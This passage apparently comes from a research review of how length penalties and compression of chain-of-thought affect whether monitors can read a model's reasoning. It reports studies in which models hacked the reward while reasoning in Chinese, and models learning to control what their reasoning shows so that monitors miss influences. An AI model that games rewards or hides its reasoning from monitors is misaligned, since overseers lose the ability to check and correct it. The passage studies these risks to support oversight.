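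Earlier studies differ on whether length penalties reduce monitorability. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from a word-count penalty, although some models learned to hack the reward while reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a penalty above a fixed length reduced monitorability in toy tasks.

Making the reasoning longer again is only a partial remedy for lost monitorability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) used compression as one way to make a model less monitorable, then tried to reverse the damage. They report that after compression, a reward for longer reasoning worked about as well as their own method. On safety benchmarks, however, it made the reasoning longer but no easier to monitor.

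The problem may grow as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining lets models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning can also make them better at controlling what their reasoning shows. A model that needs less written reasoning would lose less accuracy under a length penalty, so a team that tracks only accuracy might not notice that important steps have disappeared. This is an inference, since OpenAI's summary gives no separate result for length penalties.

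The direct evidence comes mostly from small models answering single questions, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test agents on long tasks. A team that relies on reading its model's reasoning should repeat the cue test on its own tasks before and after shortening that reasoning, and loosen the limit if the reader starts to miss influences it used to catch.
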